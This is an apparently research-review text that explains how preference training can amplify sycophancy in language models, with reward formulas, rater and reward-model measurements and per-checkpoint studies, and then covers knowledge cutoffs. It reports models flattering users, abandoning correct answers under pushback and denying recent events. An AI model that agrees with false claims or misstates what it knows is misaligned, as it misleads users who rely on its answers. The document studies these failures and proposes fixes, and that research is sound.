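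Experiments with live assistants give more support to the premise that people prefer sycophantic answers. Participants in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) rated sycophantic answers 9% higher in quality than non-sycophantic ones. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, then picked one to continue with. The sycophantic assistant was picked by 54.6% of them, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Those who picked it were especially likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

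It is less clear that people want more flattery than they already get. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) used different instructions to create four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One put accuracy first, one had no special instructions, and two were sycophantic to different degrees. About 400 people each used one version to discuss policy or get help with emails. On a separate test in which a simulated user pressed for wrong answers, the accurate version was right 81.9% of the time, the ordinary one 59.6% and the most sycophantic one 8.7%. Participants nevertheless found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. They did not rate the sycophantic versions significantly higher than the ordinary one. These ratings fit a dislike of being contradicted better than a desire for praise. If raters behave the same way, their judgements would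 push a blunt model towards ordinary politeness but not much further.

Raters and reward models may also favour confidence, which makes an agreeing answer more persuasive. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) attached high or low confidence scores to the same answers and found that every reward model tested tended to favour high confidence. Language models used as judges have a similar bias. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified* (2025), seven of them scored hedged and confident versions of job-interview answers, and all seven gave the confident versions a higher average score, by 0.41 to 1.30 points. A reply that opens with "Yes, you're right" could therefore score higher than a careful correction with caveats, because it both agrees with the user and sounds confident.

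### From a reward to a change in behaviour

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benade and Procaccia, 2026) derives how optimisation would change a model's answers if the reward favours agreement. It considers a prompt in which the user states something false, and sorts the possible answers into those that agree with the user and those that don't. Optimisation normally starts from an instruction-tuned checkpoint.

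RLHF, in its standard form, maximises the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is 1/β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. A larger β means a weaker penalty and stronger optimisation. (It is the reciprocal of the β in the DPO formula given earlier. In the ideal case DPO aims at the same solution, so the argument covers it too.) The best possible model under this objective gives each answer y the probability

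π*(y) = π_start(y) × e^(βr(y)) / Z,

where r(y) is the reward and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Training thus multiplies the probability of every answer by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. It cannot produce an answer to which the starting model gave no probability at all.

Let A be 1 for an agreeing answer and 0 for any other. The change in the probability of agreement is then exactly

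Cov(A, e^(βr)) / Z,

with the covariance taken over the starting model's answers. Agreement rises if this is positive, which means that agreeing answers tend to have the larger multipliers. When optimisation is weak, e^(βr) is close to 1 + βr, and the change is approximately

β × p(1 − p) × (average reward for agreeing − average reward for not agreeing),

where p is the starting probability of agreement. To first order, the sign of the change depends only on which group of answers earns more on average.

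Shapira and colleagues give the example of a user who asks whether muscle can turn into fat and adds, "I think the answer is Yes". Suppose the starting model agrees 40% of the time, every agreeing answer receives a reward 0.5 higher than every correction, and β is 2. Training multiplies the weight of agreement by e^(2 × 0.5), or about 2.72, relative to the weight of correction. The new weights are 0.4 × 2.72 = 1.09 for agreement and 0.6 for correction, so the trained model agrees about 64% of the time (1.09/1.69).

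If corrections instead earn 0.5 more than agreement, the multiplier for agreement becomes e^(−1), or 0.37, its weight falls to 0.15, and the model agrees only about 20% of the time. The training procedure is the same in both cases. A reward that favours corrections may also explain why best-of-N sampling with the Claude 2 reward model reduced two kinds of sycophancy, since picking the highest-scoring of several answers is another way to optimise the reward.

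A developer can also try to design a reward that makes training reduce agreement. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) proposes a reward based on the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method that compares a group of responses with one another and with their predictions about the group. The paper proves that, under its assumptions and with enough responses in the group, an honest answer receives a higher average reward than one that repeats the user's view. It treats where training would eventually settle as a separate question.

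When optimisation is strong, the type of answer with the higher average reward can become less common, because the exponential gives great weight to rare answers with very high rewards. Suppose every agreeing answer earns 1, while 95% of corrections earn 0 and the remaining 5% are excellent and earn 5. Agreement earns more on average (1 against 0.25). With β at 0.1, agreement rises from 40% to about 42%. With β at 1, the few excellent corrections receive most of the weight, and agreement falls to about 18%.

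### How raters' choices enter the reward

Shapira and colleagues trace the reward gap to the comparison data. Only pairs with one agreeing and one correcting answer matter directly, because other pairs don't compare agreement with correction. If the reward model can reproduce the raters' choice probabilities exactly, the average reward gap equals the logarithm of the odds that a rater picks the agreeing answer, averaged over these pairs. The gap of 0.5 in the example corresponds to raters who pick the agreeing answer 62% of the time, because ln(0.62/0.38) is about 0.5.

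A reward model can give agreeing answers a lower average score than corrections even when the agreeing answers win most comparisons. Suppose four fifths of them are mild and beat a correction 65% of the time, while the other fifth are blatantly wrong and win only 5% of the time. Agreement then wins 53% of comparisons overall, but its average log-odds of winning are 0.8 × 0.62 − 0.2 × 2.94, or about −0.09. The reward model therefore scores agreement slightly lower on average, because the blatantly wrong answers lower the average more than the mild ones raise it.

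Real reward models only approximate raters' choices. Shapira and colleagues prove that a bias in the labels still produces a reward gap in the same direction if the bias is large enough relative to the reward model's average error. When the error is large, the gap can have the opposite sign. A reward model can also learn to rely on surface wording. To demonstrate this, *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) inserted the phrase "Yes, you are right." into some of the answers in a training set. A standard reward model trained on this data was vulnerable to the phrase.

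Raters may prefer an answer that agrees with a false claim because they find supportive answers more pleasant, even when they don't share the belief, or because they hold the belief themselves and pick the answer that confirms it. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the second cause makes sycophancy worse when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, as happens with thumbs-up ratings in ChatGPT. If they are right, having independent raters judge the same answers should weaken the bias.

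Nobody has yet run a controlled test of the conjecture. The large gap for invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena fits it, because voters there judge answers to their own prompts. But Chatbot Arena's overall gap is smaller than HH-RLHF's, and the datasets differ in many other ways, including the models that wrote the answers and the instructions to raters.

### Measurements on real reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested how often rewards favour agreement with a false claim, using factual questions from the 2023 study by Sharma and colleagues. In some prompts the user suggested an answer, and in others the user replied to the model's answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" For each prompt, they generated 64 answers with an instruction to support the user and 64 with an instruction to be accurate. They scored every answer with three public reward models of roughly 0.4, 3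 and 7 billion parameters, each trained on human comparisons.

Corrective answers received a higher average reward for most prompts, but agreeing answers scored higher for roughly 30–40% of them, and slightly more often when the user challenged an earlier answer. The two instructions may have produced answers that differed in tone as well as content, and Shapira and colleagues did not control for length or warmth. Some of the measured preference for agreement could therefore be a preference for an encouraging style.

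They next checked whether the gap predicts behaviour. A different model wrote N answers to each prompt, and they kept the one the reward model scored highest. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward model scored agreement higher and fell on those where it scored correction higher, as the theory predicts. They also found that an instruction-tuned model was more sycophantic after RLHF. That result comes from only one pair of checkpoints, so it is much weaker evidence about preference training in general.

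*One Bias After Another* (2026) measured how often reward models that had ranked the correct answer first changed their ranking when the user suggested a wrong answer. Across five reward models and four sets of questions, the rate ranged from 11.7% to 86.9%. Size seemed to matter within one model family, where the 8-billion-parameter version changed its ranking less often than the 0.6-billion-parameter version on all four sets. But Shapira and colleagues found similar rates in their small and large reward models, though these also differed in design and training data.

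### Correcting the reward

A developer could remove the bias by collecting better labels, but Shapira and colleagues consider this often infeasible. They propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false claim. The penalty is

λ = max(0, (1/β) × ln(m₁/m₀)),

where m₁ is the average of e^(βr) over the starting model's agreeing answers and m₀ is the average over the others. In the example with a gap of 0.5, the ratio m₁/m₀ is e, so λ is 0.5 and agreement stays at 40%. If the reward already favours correction, λ is zero and training proceeds unchanged.

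Shapira and colleagues prove that, among models that agree no more often than the starting model, this model is closest to the one ordinary RLHF would have produced. It should therefore keep as much as possible of what RLHF teaches about other qualities. The guarantee is only that training will not increase agreement, so a starting model that agrees with 40% of false claims may still do so after training.

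Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take a lot of computation, so Shapira and colleagues suggest using a single average value. The developer also needs to know which prompts contain false claims and needs a reliable way to detect agreement. Agreement is often implicit, for example when an answer leaves out an objection, and a model trained against an imperfect detector may learn to agree in ways that the detector misses. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their penalty, but they point to earlier experiments in which Papadatos and Freedman lowered sycophancy by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward in best-of-N sampling.

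*One Bias After Another* tested a related fix, which removes a direction in the reward model's internal activations that separates agreement from disagreement. With the direction removed, a user's suggestion overturned a correct ranking less often in 17 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, though many of the changes were small. The rate fell from 36.5% to 16.0% in one case but rose from 75.6% to 88.7% in another, so a developer would have to check the result for each reward model.

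### Effect size, starting level and AI judges

The theory predicts whether agreement will rise or fall more reliably than it predicts the size of the change. It assumes unlimited preference data and a training process that reaches the exact optimum, while real training uses limited data and stops earlier. The size also depends on β and on how often the model agreed before training. The table applies the formula with β = 2 and assumes for simplicity that rewards are equal among agreeing answers and equal among corrections.

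| Raters pick agreement over correction | Reward gap | Agreement after training, from 5% | From 40% | From 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38% | −0.5 | 2% | 20% | 77% |
| 56% | +0.24 | 8% | 52% | 94% |
| 62% | +0.5 | 13% | 64% | 96% |
| 80% | +1.39 | 46% | 91% | 99% |

The 56% row corresponds to a six-point lean, the largest effect Sharma and colleagues found for any single feature. Even this small lean could matter under strong optimisation. With β at 4, it would raise agreement from 40% to 64%, the same increase as in the 62% row with β at 2.

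High sycophancy in an assistant is weak evidence that its preference training rewarded sycophancy. A model that agrees 90% of the time before preference training has little room to become worse, and it may still agree 77% of the time after training that favours correction. Yang and colleagues compared checkpoints from three model families and found that most of the final level of sycophancy was in place before preference training.

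The last row is relevant to labels written by AI models. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used 100 questions that express an opinion, such as whether modern art is lazy, and paired a plain and a flattering version of an answer to each. People chose the flattering version about half the time, and four reward models did so at a similar rate. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, acting as judges, chose it about 75–85% of the time. These results make doubtful, at least for general-purpose judges, the suggestion by Shapira and colleagues that feedback from explicit rules or other models might avoid the biases of human raters. The three judges date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

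The instructions given to an AI judge can add to the bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write marking guides for 20 desirable values, such as supportiveness and empathy, without mentioning sycophancy. The guide for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They then trained copies of Llama 3.2 3B Instruct by reinforcement learning, using a judge that followed either one of these guides or a guide for the opposite value.

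After 1,000 steps, the models trained on the desirable values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases on average, compared with 36.9% for the opposite values and 37.9% for a neutral judge. Inappropriate agreement was higher for the desirable value than for its opposite in all 20 pairs, and the average gap grew steadily during training, from 0.3 percentage points at step 10 to 3.0 at the end. However, Bhattacharjee and colleagues had selected values likely to have this effect, and 20 values chosen at random increased agreement in some cases and reduced it in others.

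Some AI-made preference data, including the Olmo 3 pairs that Blank and colleagues studied, involves no judgement of the answers, so surveying what raters like would not reveal sycophancy that comes from such data.

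## Where the knowledge cutoff comes from

A chat assistant has a knowledge cutoff because its developer trains the model on text collected up to some date, and the parameters then stay fixed while the world changes. Retraining costs too much to repeat every month. Information about later events is missing from the model, just as a person's birthday is missing if no training document mentions it.

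Knowledge also becomes sparse well before the last date in the training text. People keep writing about an election for years, so a crawl a month after the vote catches only a small part of what they will eventually write. The same crawl picks up pages that nobody has edited for a decade. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in the training data of OLMo 2, a predecessor of Olmo 3 whose text runs to December 2023. The study counted how often each year appears in the same sentence as past, present or future verbs. In the web text of the first pre-training stage, 2017 is the first year that appears more often with present or future verbs than with past ones. In the smaller, curated collection of the second stage, the first such year is 2023.

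### Old pages in new crawls

In *Dated Data* (2024), Cheng, Marone and colleagues introduced the term "effective cutoff" for the date that best matches a model's knowledge of a particular source, as opposed to the date its developer states. They collected monthly versions of about 5,000 of the most frequently edited Wikipedia articles, from April 2016 to April 2023, and measured a model's perplexity on the opening of each version. Perplexity is e raised to the average of −log p(next token), so it is low for text that the model predicts well. The effective cutoff for Wikipedia is the month with the lowest average perplexity.

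The method correctly gave March 2020 for Pythia, GPT-J and GPT-Neo, which were all trained on the Pile, a public collection with a Wikipedia copy from that month. RedPajama's training data included a copy from March 2023, but the model's effective cutoff was in mid-2019. FalconRW's developers excluded wikipedia.org, but the model still had an effective Wikipedia cutoff of about January 2020 because other websites reproduce the articles.

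Cheng and colleagues then searched the training sets and found two causes. New crawls contain a lot of old material. Over 80% of the Wikipedia documents in RedPajama's data were versions from before 2023. Deduplication, which is supposed to remove repeated documents, missed copies that differed only in details such as spacing or citation numbers. As a result, the old versions appeared many times and the 2023 copy usually appeared once. Comparing two Pythia models supports this account. The Pile deliberately includes its March 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times. When the developers trained Pythia on a deduplicated Pile, the sharp minimum at March 2020 disappeared and the effective cutoff moved earlier.

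Perplexity is a poor guide to when a model's training data ends. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that it missed that date by 2.7 years on average across 13 base models. A test based on verb tense was more accurate. A model will continue "In 1960 there" with "was", and the first year for which "is" or "will" became more likely was within ten months of the end of the training data on average. Perplexity instead identifies the version of Wikipedia that the model predicts best.

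### Answering as of an earlier year

A model may have learned a recent fact and still give the old one. In *Set the Clock*, Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024) built 20,148 questions from Wikipedia tables, each with at least five different correct answers between 2000 and 2023. Llama 2 70B's training text ended in September 2022, but the model's answers best matched the facts of 2019.

They then fine-tuned the model on 5,000 questions with the answers for 2022, favouring questions it could already get right in some of ten attempts. On new questions, its score against the 2022 answers rose from 17.2 to 27.9 on a 100-point measure of word overlap. Adding "as of year 2022" and five worked examples to the prompt raised the score to 27.4 without fine-tuning. This prompt contains none of the answers, so most of the gain must come from facts the model had already stored. Fine-tuning on Natural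 Questions, an older general question set, shifted its answers towards 2017, which suggests that ordinary instruction data can make an assistant's answers more out of date.

Llama 2 is several generations old, but models from 2026 still have the same default. On 1 July 2025, Vietnam merged its 63 provinces into 34. In *ViAdminShift*, Phan and Nguyen (2026) asked 67 models which province various old addresses belong to. When the question mentioned the reform, 20 of the models named the new province for at least half of the addresses. When it didn't, 14 of those 20 gave the new province alone at most 11% of the time. When the question began "as of" a recent month, six of them reached 100%.

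An old address in the question may lead a model to answer with the old province, and this explains the result for some models. When Phan and Nguyen used the new names of wards, Claude Opus 5.5 usually named the new province first. But DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash still gave the old province for 82% of the names that had also existed before the reform.

### Measured cutoffs of newer models

Developers rarely give outsiders the token probabilities that perplexity requires, so recent studies test models with questions instead. For *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,713 questions about unpredictable news events from 2021 to 2025, such as the date of an actor's death. They then used an algorithm to search for dates at which a model's accuracy suddenly dropped. They also asked each model for its cutoff.

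| Model | Developer's date | Model's own answer | Measured drops | Abstained after last drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Oct 2023 | Oct 2023 | Oct 2023 | 99% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Dec 2023 | Dec 2023 | Feb 2023, Sep 2023 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Jan 2025 | Apr 2024 | Feb 2023, Dec 2024 | 95% |
| Grok 4 | Nov 2024 | Late 2023 | Nov 2024, Jan 2025 | 77% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Aug 2024 | Nov 2023 | Feb 2023, May 2024 | 46% |
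| GPT-OSS-120B | Mid-2024 | Sep 2021 | Sep 2023 | 32% |
| Gemma 3 4B | Aug 2024 | Nov 2023 | Jan 2024 | 13% |

Pęzik and colleagues suggest that models with two drops learned from several bodies of text with different end dates. That may be true, but more than ten models from nine developers have a drop in February 2023. So many developers are unlikely to have changed their data at the same point, so a change in the questions or in the news available online would be a better explanation.

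The effective cutoff also depends on the kind of fact. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 2,226 dated American facts, mostly monthly economic figures and share prices. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy fell to chance on facts dated after mid-2021, over two years before the drop Pęzik and colleagues found with news events. GPT-5's knowledge of these figures ended in the third quarter of 2024, in line with its stated cutoff of September 2024.

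Jia (2026), in *HindsightBench*, repeatedly asked 15 models for economic outcomes after a given date and found effective cutoffs up to eight months earlier than the stated ones. The effective cutoff can also be later than the stated one. According to *Re-Search* (2026), DeepSeek's public summary dates some of V4-Flash's data to no later than about May 2025, while Jia's estimate for the model is July. Sources can also differ on the stated date because a developer may give more than one. Anthropic gives two for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and *Re-Search* lists only the later one.

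### What sets each date

A model's knowledge, the cutoff date it reports and its estimate of today's date come from different parts of its training and use.

Pre-training sets what the model knows, and the text used last can have a large effect on that knowledge. In the smaller OLMo 2 model, the model's choice of verb tense implied that the year was 2021 after the first pre-training stage and 2023 after the second. The implied year then stayed about the same through post-training. Zhao and colleagues showed that fine-tuning can still change which year's facts the model uses.

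Nobody has isolated the stage that sets the cutoff a model reports. The date cannot simply reflect the model's knowledge, since GPT-OSS-120B gives September 2021 as its cutoff, two years before the measured drop in its knowledge. That date is the cutoff of GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT. Newer models may have picked it up from ChatGPT conversations in their training text, though Pęzik and colleagues did not test that. The software around a model can also supply the date through a chat template, the fixed text it wraps around a conversation before the model processes it. All six templates examined in *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) include a knowledge cutoff.

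The years in the instruction-tuning data largely determine which year a model gives as the current one. Van Adrichem and colleagues tested this by putting ten prompts about the current year to the smaller OLMo 2 base model. The answers averaged 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years. After instruction tuning, every prompt produced 2023, the most common year in the tuning data. They then repeated the tuning with every year in the data shifted by a fixed amount. A shift of 200 years produced a model that gave the current year as 2223, and all eight shifted versions came within a year of their target. When they removed the examples containing years, the model still answered consistently, but the answer was 2021.

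The grammatical sense of the present was harder to move. It stayed near 2020 in five of the eight versions. In the other three, which had targets of 2029, 2041 and 2058, it moved most or all of the way to the target.

A model's parameters do not update as time passes, so a model that correctly gave the year as 2023 when it was new will give the same answer in 2026, unless the prompt contains the date. Many services add the date to the prompt without telling the user, so a correct date from an assistant is not evidence that the model learned it in training. *Dating the Model* (2026) reports that Qwen3, whose own chat template has no date, correctly answered "July 10, 2026" through the service OpenRouter, with no internet access and an empty system prompt (the instructions that precede a conversation).

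### Denying recent events

A model that answers as though the year were 2024 may treat an event from 2025 as a prediction or a mistake by the user. Its training text also predates the event, so a denial is a plausible continuation. In January 2026, the philosopher Brian Earp asked ChatGPT 5.2 why María Corina Machado had received the Nobel Peace Prize, which she had won three months earlier. *Who won the Nobel Peace Prize?* (Earp, 2026) describes how the assistant "doubles down" on a false claim about recent history.

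Models sometimes deny having information that they have. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that denied knowing of any event from November 2023 onward, in line with its stated cutoff, and warns that actual knowledge can run a few months past such a date. Qian and colleagues found a large gap between claimed and measured knowledge even for older facts. GPT-5 picked the correct value from four options for 76% of the facts that could not be guessed by a simple rule, but claimed to know only 38% of the full set. Among facts it said it did not know, it was right 61% of the time, against about 27% by chance. Recognising a value is easier than recalling it, so some of these denials may have been reasonable.

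Telling GPT-5 that today was a date just before the event reduced how often the model claimed to know about it from 39% to 1%. The model still had the knowledge, since its accuracy hardly changed (76% without the instruction, 75% with it).

### From a missing fact to a false answer

The cutoff explains why a model lacks a fact, but the model hallucinates only if it answers anyway. Pęzik and colleagues told every model to write "I don't know" when it did not know the answer. After its measured drop, GPT-4o abstained on 99% of the questions. Gemma 3 4B abstained on 13% and attempted the rest, with an average score of 0.14 out of 2. Both models lacked the facts, so the cutoff cannot account for the difference. Post-training probably accounts for some of it. Size probably does too, since the larger Gemma 3 abstained on 46%.

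Many of these questions contained a date, which made them relatively easy to recognise as recent. "Who is the mayor of Norvale?" has no date, so a model that abstains on dated questions may still confidently name Ana Reyes. In a real case of this kind, Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B whether a blood lead level of 15 µg/dL in factory workers required action. It cited older, less protective American thresholds and did not mention that the European Union had adopted 15 as its limit in February 2024, after the model's cutoff.

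### How far a date or a search helps

A date in the system prompt reliably corrects the date a model gives as today's. Van Adrichem and colleagues trained a version of OLMo 2 with the year in its system prompt, then tested it with 351 different years. It gave the year in the prompt 94.6% of the time, but its verb tenses matched that year only 1.7% of the time.

A date is less effective at bringing out recent facts. Phan and Nguyen put today's date in the system prompt of 12 models that knew about the Vietnamese reform, with step-by-step reasoning off. Ten still gave only the old province for 68–100% of the addresses. Adding "as of" and the month to the question worked better, and with reasoning on, it eliminated these answers in seven of eight models. Each figure comes from a single run on 80 addresses, so small differences mean little. The date also led Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3 to wrongly move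 some unaffected wards to a neighbouring province.

The dates in the chat template make a large difference for at least one model. Muse-Glimmer-30B, an open model from Meta, gave only the new province for 55% of old addresses with its normal template, which states its cutoff and today's date, and for 9% without those lines.

A model can't recall a fact it never absorbed, whatever the prompt, so it needs a search tool or some other source of text. Phan and Nguyen tested this by supplying passages to the models. Seven small models that did not know about the reform answered about a third of a broader set of questions correctly from memory, and 71–98% correctly with an up-to-date passage. When the prompt contained both an old and a new passage, 14–30% of their answers were out of date, and labelling each passage with its date helped by at most four percentage points. Five models that already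 knew about the reform gave outdated answers at most 5% of the time, but they also differed from the small models in size or developer.

These figures probably overstate the benefit of a live search, because most of the new passages were short, generated from official tables, and cleaner than ordinary web pages. In a live search, the model must also decide to search and then find the right page. Phan and Nguyen gave six models a tool that returns today's date, but switched reasoning off and didn't tell the models to use the tool. Five never called it. The sixth, GPT-6-Luna, called it for 29% of the questions and answered with the old province every time.

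## Sycophancy measured at each training stage

Preference training can make a model more or less agreeable, depending on which answers the reward favours. Researchers therefore cannot work out from the mathematics how much of an assistant's sycophancy comes from that stage, and have to test models before and after it. For several years, their results conflicted.

### The early disagreement

Yao and colleagues recount early results from tests of whether a model agrees with an opinion the user has stated. *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez et al., 2022) found that large base models already agreed with the user and that RLHF neither added to this tendency nor removed it. *Simple Synthetic Data Reduces Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2023) found the tendency in base versions of Google's PaLM with at least 62 billion parameters, and more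 of it after instruction tuning. Further fine-tuning on synthetic data then reduced it.

In August 2023 the blogger nostalgebraist reran one of the 2022 tests, about opinions on language research, on OpenAI's base models. They showed little or no sycophancy at any size, and only the later instruction-tuned models clearly agreed with the user.

All these models were closed, so outsiders could not examine the training stages to find out why the results differed. The studies from 2026 use open models, and developers have released a checkpoint from each stage for several of them.

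### Three tests of three open models

Yang and colleagues ran three tests on every main checkpoint of Olmo 3 7B, Hugging Face's SmolLM3 3B, and Tülu 3 8B, which the Allen Institute trained from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B base model.

SycEval tests whether a model keeps its factual answers under pressure, here on 500 mathematics and 500 medical questions. When a model answered correctly, GPT-5.5 wrote rebuttals arguing for a particular wrong answer. One simply contradicted the model, and the others added a claim of expertise, a false justification or an invented journal article. The model received each rebuttal twice, once after its answer and once in a fresh prompt ahead of the question. The score is the share of these exchanges in which a correct answer became a wrong one.

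In the opinion test, taken from the 2022 study by Perez and colleagues, a user describes their background and views and asks the model to choose between two positions. A model that ignored those views would agree with the user about 50% of the time. The social test, ELEPHANT, uses requests for advice and statements with a questionable premise. Its score is the average of four rates: emotional validation on each of two prompt sets, avoidance of direct guidance, and acceptance of the premise.

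| Test | Model | Base | After instruction tuning | After preference training | Released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| SycEval | Olmo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Opinion | Olmo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Opinion | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
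| Social | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| Social | Olmo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| Social | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

In every row, the score after instruction tuning is at least 92% of the score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine rows, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Across all nine rows, the score rose by an average of only 0.3 points. Yang and colleagues conclude that preference training is probably not the main cause of sycophancy in these models.

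The 92% figure somewhat understates the effect of preference training, because what matters on the opinion test is how far a model scores above 50%. Tülu 3 scored 34.8 points above 50% after instruction tuning and 42.0 points above it after preference training, so 83% of the final excess was already present before preference training. Preference training also accounted for over a third of the model's total rise from the base score.

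The social average hides larger changes that partly cancel out or aren't included in it. On forum posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, preference training made Olmo 3 more likely to validate the poster's emotions (from 74.0% to 87.6%) and to avoid giving direct guidance (from 65.8% to 83.9%), but less likely to accept the poster's account (from 87.7% to 70.5%). Of these three rates, the average includes only emotional validation.

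Different forms of social sycophancy also appear at different stages. On general advice questions, Olmo 3 validated the user's feelings in 47.1% of its coherent replies as a base model and 84.1% after instruction tuning. People who answered the same questions did so 19.3% of the time. Instruction tuning hardly changed how often the model accepted a questionable premise, because the base model already did so in 86.2% of its coherent replies.

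Training can move two kinds of sycophancy in opposite directions. SmolLM3 has a mid-training stage on reasoning data between the base model and instruction tuning. After mid-training, its SycEval score was 24.5%, far below its scores at the stages before and after, while its agreement with the user's opinion had risen to 96.1%.

RLVR produced the largest later rise in the table. It raised Olmo 3's opinion score from 81.8% to 93.5%, and its score on political questions from 75.2% to 93.0%. Tülu 3's opinion score rose by only 1.5 points at the same stage. Because Olmo 3's RLVR also uses general chat prompts, rewards for checkable answers may not have caused the rise.

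### Scoring the training data

Yang and colleagues also looked for sycophancy in the training data, using a "sycophancy direction" in each model's internal activations that tracks sycophantic answers. To find it, they gave each released model 450 opinion questions, once followed by the answer that agrees with the user and once by the other answer, and averaged the difference in activations. Adding the direction to the activations while the model wrote made SmolLM3 and Tülu 3 clearly more sycophantic on 20 test prompts. Olmo 3's score hardly changed, rising from 27.2 to 28.0 on a judge's 100-point scale.

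Yang and colleagues then measured how strongly samples of training data activated this direction. On average, preference data activated it as strongly as instruction-tuning data in SmolLM3, more strongly in Olmo 3 and less strongly in Tülu 3. But instruction tuning used between 7 and 43 times as many examples, and the four datasets that activated the direction most strongly in each model came from that stage, so they suggest that models may see the most sycophantic material during instruction tuning.

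This evidence is weaker than the test scores. Olmo 3's highest-scoring dataset is made up of math word problems, such as one in which a farmer called Mr. Johnson weighs his cattle to check a news report. Solving that problem isn't sycophantic. High-scoring datasets tend to contain named people and cheerful words, so the direction may partly track tone or subject.

Counting examples is also a poor measure for preference training, because DPO learns from the difference between the chosen and rejected answers. In all three model families, the chosen answers activated the direction more strongly than the rejected ones. Even a small dataset could have a large effect if this difference is consistent.

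Assigning sycophancy to instruction tuning is also difficult because frontier models that had already been through preference training wrote much of the instruction-tuning data. If GPT-4.1 learned to flatter from its raters, a smaller model could learn the habit by imitating GPT-4.1's answers. Comparing the smaller model's checkpoints would then suggest that instruction tuning caused the flattery, although the habit began in another company's preference training. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule this out, because the frontier models' training recipes are secret.

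### Firmness, push and flips

According to Yao and colleagues, studies disagree partly because they count how often a model changes its answer, which depends on both how strongly a suggestion pushes the model and how firm its original answer is. The researchers measured these two factors separately in 13 checkpoints from the Olmo 2, Llama 3.1, Tülu 3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral families, using four sets of multiple-choice questions. All the models in the main experiments had seven or eight billion parameters.

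A model's firmness is ln(p(own answer) / p(suggested answer)) before the user suggests an answer, and the push is how much the suggestion lowers this log ratio. The model flips when the suggested answer becomes its most probable one, which requires a push at least as large as the firmness. In the following invented example, a user tells two models "I think the answer is B" when both favour C.

| | Probability of C and B before | Firmness | Probability of C and B after | Push | Flips to B? |
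|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.60 and 0.20 | 1.1 | 0.26 and 0.64 | 2.0 | Yes |
| Model 2 | 0.96 and 0.01 | 4.6 | 0.90 and 0.07 | 2.0 | No |

The suggestion influences both models equally, because it divides the odds of C against B by about 7.4 in each. Model 2 would still score as less sycophantic on a test that counts flips.

In real models, post-training made the typical lead of a model's own answer over its second choice two to twenty times as large, depending on the model and the questions. A released model may therefore change its answer less often than its base model, even if a suggestion shifts both equally. This could help explain why instruction tuning lowered the SycEval scores of all three model families that Yang and colleagues tested.

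### Deference to a claim in the prompt

Yao and colleagues tested deference by varying who made the claim before each question, how reliable that person was and how strongly they put it. Every base model already distinguished between sources. For example, a professor's statement moved the base models further than one from a stranger who "gets these things wrong almost every time".

Post-training mostly preserved this ranking. The researchers picked ten pairs of suggestions, such as the user's insistence and the professor's, and checked which of the two had the larger push in each base model and in its released descendant. The same suggestion had the larger push in both models in 196 of 200 cases.

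Part of the effect comes from merely mentioning an option rather than from deference. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" contains no opinion about the answer, but it still moved models towards B, 50–100% as much as the professor's statement did. In the base models, a professor's or user's opinion added only about one unit of log-odds to the effect of a mention alone, which means it multiplied the odds by about 2.7.

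In Olmo 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, this addition grew to between two and four units by the released version, which multiplies the odds by 7 to 55. In the models built on Llama 3.1, including Tülu 3, it stayed close to its level in the base model. So deference originates in pre-training in all these families, and post-training strengthens it in some of them.

### Capitulation to an objection

The results differed when the user objected after the model had answered. Yao and colleagues used the reply "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", which gives no reason and names no other answer. They sorted the questions a model had answered correctly into five groups by how firm its answers were, so they could compare checkpoints on answers of similar firmness.

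Base models mostly kept their answers. They abandoned almost none of their firmest answers and at most 20% in any other group, except for Qwen2.5 on its two least firm groups. The released models abandoned more than half of their least firm answers and between 6% and 52% of their firmest. The base models kept their answers less often on one of the four datasets, whose questions had only two options.

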